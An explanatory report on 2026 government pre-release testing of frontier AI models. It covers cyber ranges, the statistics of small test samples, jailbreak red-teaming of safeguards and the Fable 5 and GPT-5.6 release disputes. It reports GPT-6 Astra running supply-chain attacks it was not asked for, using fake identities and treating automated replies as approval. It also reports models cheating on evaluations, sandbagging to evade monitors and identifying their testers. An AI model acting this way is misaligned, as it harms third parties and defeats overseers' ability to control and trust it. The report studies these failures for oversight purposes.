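Cyber ranges come closest to measuring a whole attack. In UK AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to work its way to full control. Testers record whether it finishes and how many steps it completes. In April 2026, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

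Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a site where computers control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the machinery. The following month, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

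Both networks had planted weaknesses and no defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. UK AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route in. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company with commercial research to protect, and the model has to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research department's main administrator account. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

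GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the successful models formed theories about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments to check them, and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

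The table gives each model's results and a 95 percent interval for its true success rate, which is the rate it would have over a very large number of runs on the same range.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
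| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

UK AISI's April and May reports give the number of attempts and the token budgets, but not how many days the testers had. Run times on the Zero Energy range allow a rough estimate. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At those speeds, a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs done one after another would take about eight days, and eleven GPT-6 Astra runs about 20. With several copies of the range running at once, either set would fit easily into a month. Building Zero Energy would have taken more than a month, so a tester needs suitable ranges ready before the model arrives.

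### Attacks that nobody requested

The tests above measure what a model can do when told to attack. UK AISI has also studied whether models attack when doing so would help with their task but is outside their instructions. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulation where the model could carry out a supply-chain attack by slipping harmful code into software that other people would install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

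Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to a specific list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

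OpenAI viewed the same model more favourably. Its safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation using more than 54,000 examples of internal work with Codex, its coding tool. Both findings could be correct, because a model could behave better on ordinary work and worse in the rare situations where breaking the rules would help it finish. Most coding jobs give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to decide what to test.

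Such a result may matter as much as a score on a cyber range to a government deciding whether to let its own staff use a model. It also shows how much testing depends on knowing what to look for. UK AISI says that past incidents help testers find related failures, but that spotting entirely new ones is still an unsolved technical problem.

### How much ten runs can establish

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could be higher or lower than 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson score formula, is about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 successes in 10 runs, it would be about 31 to 83 percent.

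Ten runs are too few to tell whether the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differ in their success rates on The Last Ones. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 60 percent. The April model and GPT-5.5 both scored 3 out of 10, but ten runs are also too few to show that they are equally capable.

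Counting steps gives more information about each run than recording only whether the model finished. A model that reaches step 31 and one that gets stuck at step 5 both fail, but the first is clearly closer to a working attack. By this measure, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

If a model fails all ten runs, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 26 percent. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model that breaks into one network in five would do so about 11 percent of the time, and testers could mistake it for harmless.

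To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 runs without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Even then, an attacker who made 100 attempts with a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders before the attacker could make 100 attempts.

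Testers could complete 299 runs in 30 days if they used several copies of Zero Energy at once. One copy could handle 46 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, so they would need seven running constantly, or 19 at GPT-6 Astra's slower pace. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 299 runs would cost roughly $50,000 to $130,000. These figures come from successful runs, and failed runs may last longer because the model keeps going until its budget is gone. Still, a government could afford the computing. Checking the results would be harder for people, since 299 runs of 73 million tokens would produce almost 22 billion tokens of transcripts.

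These intervals account only for chance differences between runs. Three hundred runs on the same network would give a precise success rate for that network, but they wouldn't show how well the model would do on a hospital's network.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence

A model can fail a task that it would solve with a larger token budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest puzzles every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but it sometimes failed the sixth. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved that one every time too. UK AISI keeps the low limit and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models from different years, and it acknowledges that both understate what models can do.

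Larger token budgets improve results on the ranges too. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. UK AISI has also found that raising the limits changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. An official comparing two reports whose tests used different token budgets could mistake the effect of the budget for a difference between the models.

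Elicitation depends on more than budget, and nobody knows in advance which other improvements will turn a failure into a success. UK AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. It has since released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, which would help testers who have only a month. But a model that fails under the testers' best set-up could still succeed under someone else's, and a criminal group can keep improving its methods for a year after release.

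The model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results on GPT-6 Astra, which might have behaved differently once it noticed signs of a simulation. Models can also learn details about who is testing them. In April 2026, the institute described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

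A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so without being told to evade monitoring. OpenAI stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had pushed the model to evade its monitors.

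Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect. In late 2025, UK AISI published an experiment that evaluated ten detection methods. One team prepared several models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell the underperformers from models that were simply weaker. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform. Government testers might not be able to use this method unless the developer lets them train the model.

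Test suites can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest puzzles every time, even with the small token budget. The institute says that without the limit on tokens, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. An agency that used only these puzzles might see no change in score when a better model arrived and conclude that nothing important had happened. Zero Energy was supposed to solve this problem, but a model has already succeeded on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian.

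Finally, the model that people get may differ from the one that officials tested. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower three times, which the April checkpoint had never done, although the difference between them on The Last Ones could have been luck. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release. An official who relied on the first report would have underestimated the model, whether the extra ability came from further training or the April attempts were unlucky.

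Testing an unfinished model is hard to avoid when the tests have to come before release. UK AISI's alignment tests in 2025 included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that the institute tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra than the one OpenAI put on sale. A developer can reduce uncertainty about whether the results still apply by telling testers what it has changed since the tested version, and testers can repeat a small set of attacks on the final version. If the final version fails attacks that the earlier one completed, the testers have to work out whether it has lost the ability or just needs different instructions.

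Low scores are more useful for comparing models than for establishing that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy meant little while nobody knew whether the network had a way in. When the two Astra models found one, Sol's failures became evidence that it was less capable than they were under those conditions. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. UK AISI had also found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such comparisons help an agency decide which model to examine first.

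### Why a success counts however short the test

None of these problems undermines a genuine success. If a model takes over a simulated network once, it can do so, and a larger budget or a better scaffold wouldn't change that. Testers need only one successful run, not 299, to refute the claim that a model can't do something, and that run may come quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

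Developers have also made decisions based on short tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and its own evaluations "over the past few days" that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It hadn't yet established that Astra had them, but it had enough evidence to warn the public.

However, testers have to make sure that a success is genuine. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber puzzles. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the testing software to make it reveal the flag. The Decoder gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand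 before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results came from cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, but that monitor can miss cases, so people still have to read transcripts. The institute warns that this work delays reliable results and that time pressure could make it hard to do properly. Cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model may complete a task in five hours, but officials may need several more days before they can rely on the result.

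A mistake in the set-up can also change what a success means. An error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords and had to work out for themselves how to reach the administrator's account. But the result shows what they can do once inside a network, and is much weaker evidence that they can get into one. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

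The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network in other ways. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for an attack, and UK AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. His reason, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

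UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, as in its other cyber tests, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter controls on risky cyber requests and requires extra security checks for wider access. The danger to the public from a model that can take over a hardened network therefore depends heavily on whether those controls hold.

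## What tests of safeguards can show in thirty days

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A government team that gets a new model for a month should therefore expect to get past its safeguards. The team can measure how much work that takes, and the developer may be able to fix the vulnerability before launch. If the team finds no jailbreak, the result is harder to interpret.

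### The layers between a model and a misuser

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.5 to help break into a hospital's network. The model should refuse, because OpenAI trained it to turn down requests that clearly enable crimes such as stealing passwords. If it starts to help anyway, a small, fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity. If so, a second model compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers added for the next model, which read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through.

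OpenAI also monitors accounts over time. An account that triggers enough warnings goes to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its monitors a wider view of high-risk users' activity, because a harmful project may look innocent in any one conversation.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme uses identity checks to give verified defenders help that ordinary users of GPT-5.5 can't get, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws. With Astra, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

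OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for a single task. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attack that needed a new jailbreak for each one would become exponentially harder as the exchanges added up. Suppose an attack takes 20 exchanges and each jailbreak has a 50 percent chance of working. If one refusal ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds about once in a million tries. But if the attacker can try again after each refusal, the attack takes only about 40 requests on average. OpenAI's argument holds only if refusals have consequences, such as a ban. A universal jailbreak gets the attacker through every exchange with few refusals, which leaves less evidence for account monitoring to detect.

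### How a red team examines each layer

A red team is a group of testers who pose as attackers. To test a model's trained refusals, the team can switch off the other safeguards and count how often the model complies with prohibited requests. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

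Filters are harder to test from outside, because an attacker sees only that an attempt failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. The company also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both governments' testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which showed them how close each attempt had come.

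This access makes a red team faster than a real attacker would be. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI worked, so the testers could continue after attempts that might have gotten an ordinary user banned, but they could still count the warnings. By the end of the work in summer 2025, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. That is less reassuring if the attacker is a well-funded group with many accounts.

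Testing identity checks takes different skills. A red team could apply for trusted access under an invented identity and see whether the developer noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention such a test in their accounts of the 2025 work, although tiered access now restricts who can use the most dangerous cyber abilities.

Testers also need to check how often safeguards block legitimate work. A filter that blocked every question about computer security would do very well in a jailbreak test, but defenders couldn't use the model for their work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some harmless users. Its outside advisers on GPT-5.5 wanted help with many kinds of authorised research on software flaws to remain available to everyone.

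### What government testers have found

UK AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes to break, and the second took more than seven hours. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck could explain some of the difference. If the two systems were equally strong and discoveries came at random, a gap this large would appear about 5 percent of the time. But the testers broke the first system with a publicly known weakness and had to invent a new attack for the second, which makes a real improvement more likely.

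Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI explains that some monitors cover only one kind of misuse, and that a category is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, since a defender and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program.

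More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort the developer puts into them.

The clearest published result on cyber safeguards comes from UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5, in which its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn conversations where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model in April 2026 without that confirmation. OpenAI reported that the final configuration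 blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate tests by outside experts. This is useful evidence about attacks OpenAI already knew of, but it comes from the developer.

UK AISI again bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.6, finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks were severe because they kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running about 970 processors for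 30 days.

OpenAI reports that Astra has much stronger resistance to jailbreaks, including during longer tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. A figure in hours from government testers would be easier to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its Claude models, before and after the company released them. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the work took. It says the testers found several universal jailbreaks, and that one of them led the company to restructure its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness.

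CAISI's best-documented find in an OpenAI product came in July 2025, when it discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but it later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access to the product had helped CAISI understand its design, but CAISI attacked the released version. Some of the benefit of early access may therefore come after launch.

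The table summarises the published results on safeguards against misuse.

| System and safeguards tested | Tester | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Developer's fix | Government retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, biological misuse | UK AISI | 10 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | UK AISI | More than 7 hours | Not reported | Not reported |
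| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological misuse | UK AISI | Not reported | Several fixes, after more than a dozen reports | Yes, over repeated rounds |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Not reported | Patches and a redesign | Testers received later versions |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | UK AISI | 6 hours | Several updates | Final configuration not verified |
| GPT-5.6, cyber misuse | UK AISI | Within hours for some | Reported attacks mitigated | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

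Most of this information comes from the companies whose products were tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the two companies' blog posts for the details, and so does the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Companies have a reason to publicise flaws they have fixed. OpenAI's admission that UK AISI couldn't verify the GPT-5.5 fix is more convincing, because it doesn't benefit the company.

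### What a month without a jailbreak means

Suppose a team spends 400 hours attacking a model and finds no severe bypass, meaning a way past the safeguards that gives an attacker substantial help. Two or three full-time testers could do that much work in 30 days. How much we can learn from this result depends on how often testers usually find such bypasses. If discoveries come at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT).

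If the safeguards are weak enough to yield one severe bypass per 100 expert-hours, the team should find four on average, and its chance of finding none is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. With moderate safeguards, which yield one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. A month without a severe bypass is therefore good evidence that the safeguards aren't weak, but little evidence that they are better than moderate.

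To rule out an average of one discovery per 1,000 hours with 95 percent confidence, the team would need to test for about 3,000 hours without finding a hole, which is a month's work for about 18 people. Finding a hole can be much quicker, and with GPT-5.5 it took six hours. But a single discovery after six hours is weak evidence about the average time, because it is consistent with an average anywhere from about two hours to about 240. Even if the average were 240 hours, testers would usually find a hole within 400 hours.

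The public will keep looking for bypasses for much longer than a month. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far more time than its experts to develop a strong jailbreak. If outsiders achieve only a hundredth as much per hour as experts, a million hours of their attempts would equal 10,000 expert-hours, enough to find about ten severe bypasses in moderate safeguards. If one person published a bypass, others could use it without repeating the work, as UK AISI did with the system it broke in 10 minutes.

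The formula also assumes that discoveries come at a steady rate. Testers may instead slow down after finding the easy bypasses, or speed up as they learn how the system works. Anthropic says sustained collaboration lets outside teams find more complex flaws than a single evaluation would. Four hundred hours of testing by people new to a system may therefore be weaker evidence than 400 hours by a team that has tested its earlier versions.

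### Find, fix and retest

Finding a jailbreak is more useful than finding none in a month of testing, because it gives the developer something specific to repair. The testers report the attack in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. The developer then changes a filter, retrains a model or corrects a setting, and the testers repeat the attack and try variations on it. If the fix works, the public gets a safer model, though nobody knows how many other jailbreaks remain.

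OpenAI and UK AISI worked this way on biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. Their teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix parts of its products, improve how it enforced its policies and train its classifiers further. In UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI's engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch. At one round a week, a 30-day window would allow about four rounds.

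How long a fix takes depends on the flaw. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day, but restructuring a whole set of safeguards, as Anthropic did, would presumably take much longer. Whether testers have time to check a fix also depends on when they report the flaw. If they report a jailbreak on day 3 and the developer fixes it by day 10, the testers have nearly three weeks to attack the new version. If they report it on day 27, the developer may launch with a fix that nobody outside the company has checked.

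The retest is the easiest step to miss, as happened with GPT-5.5. A developer could reduce this risk by giving testers the exact configuration it plans to launch while there are still a few days left to correct mistakes.

Measuring how long testers need to find the next jailbreak is a better test of a fix than repeating only the original attack, because a developer can block one version of an attack and leave the weakness that made it possible. If that time rises from six hours to 60, the safeguards have probably improved. UK AISI could still jailbreak GPT-5.6 after the fixes made before launch.

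OpenAI runs jailbreaks it already knows against new models, including Astra, to check that earlier fixes still work. Government testers could do the same with their own collection of jailbreaks.

The cycle also gives officials a way to judge their own work. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that CAISI's credibility will depend less on how many models it has evaluated than on whether its assessments change what companies release and how. Testers have changed the product if they find a serious flaw and confirm that the developer has fixed it.

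### What the cycle leaves out

Developers keep changing safeguards after release and may loosen them. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended and would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It also described GPT-5.6's safeguards as a conservative starting point. Officials who test a model just before launch may therefore see it at its most restrictive. Safeguards can also get stronger after launch. OpenAI, for example, has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock.

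Testing can continue for as long as the developer keeps making changes. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a limited preview, and it says ongoing work with governments can be more valuable than a single evaluation before launch. Executive Order 14409 allows such cooperation but doesn't require it.

Many people also use a model through another company's product, such as a coding tool. OpenAI may then see thousands of users as a single business customer. It lets such customers attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. If a customer doesn't use the identifiers, this is harder to do when OpenAI sees signs of an attack. A month spent testing ChatGPT wouldn't show how well this works in other products. UK AISI also warns that some kinds of business access, including tools for training a model further,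 may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

A thief who copied the model's parameters could avoid most of the safeguards. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a stolen copy would have only its trained refusals, which are inexpensive to remove. OpenAI protects its parameters with access controls, limits on what data can leave its systems, and programmes to detect insider threats. For Astra, it added stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, Campus Technology reports. A red team looking for jailbreaks doesn't test these protections. Officials would need a separate security inspection, including attempts to break into the developer's network.

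Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals and switch off its filters without having to steal the weights, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some developers may be able to limit the danger by removing harmful material from the training data, and UK AISI has seen early evidence that this can work. But it isn't yet clear how precisely this method can remove dangerous skills while leaving useful ones, which is a particular problem in cybersecurity.

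Officials should therefore assume that attackers can use all of an open-weight model's abilities. Safeguards on closed models can still delay misuse and give defenders time to prepare, but only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, often within months.

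## What happened to models that governments reviewed in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after Anthropic launched it. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to small groups of users before the public, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Governments had some part in each of these launches, but most of the known details come from the companies, which have a commercial interest in the models and have said far more than officials have.

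The Fable and GPT-5.6 cases also came before the administration finished its framework for the 30-day window. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear on 29 July.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend software.

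Officials had already examined Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say when officials first got access.

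At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The directive could apply inside the country because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

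The directive came without detailed grounds. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government described the source as a trusted partner. The researchers' prompts had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the directive, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

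Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no ability they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

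Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. British testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are much worse, in every system they had examined by the end of 2025, so no developer could meet a standard of zero jailbreaks. The government may have applied a different standard, but it hasn't published one.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help settle such disputes. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would then take, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability and range of attacks. But the technique, asking a model to fix some code, takes little skill and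 would occur to many people, so it might score high on ease and discoverability. An official who cared most about those two criteria could still want the model withdrawn.

The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again, but didn't mention restoring Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 users regained access on 1 July.

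By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old safeguards did. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work for attackers, blocking the technique barely hinders them.

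The government also gained promises about later models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Lutnick told Reuters Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and on future releases. Anthropic itself promised expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their tests. Executive Order 14409 can't require any of this. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier or the promises did more to end the suspension.

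Pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic from a recall. The testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, but the government acted on a narrow one that a business partner reported. A developer that gives officials a month to test its next model still can't be sure they will accept the result after someone finds a new bypass.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it launched that day with only a small group of partners because the administration asked it to. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the first release was confined to the United States. Gold gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason, not any particular flaw.

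Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government who the participants were. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information relayed in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman's public comments fit what he told employees. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

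On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. The extra time may have been useful, because British testers had found universal jailbreaks in the model before launch and OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during the limited preview. But OpenAI was already fixing those jailbreaks, and it hasn't said that American officials required any particular fix before the wider release.

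Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February, when the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that people had wondered whether the government was singling the company out in the Fable case. Two weeks after the Fable order, the government restricted OpenAI too, although it made a request rather than issuing an order as it had with Anthropic.

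### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September, and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before release and found that it launched supply-chain attacks without being asked. The date American officials got access and what they asked for are not public.

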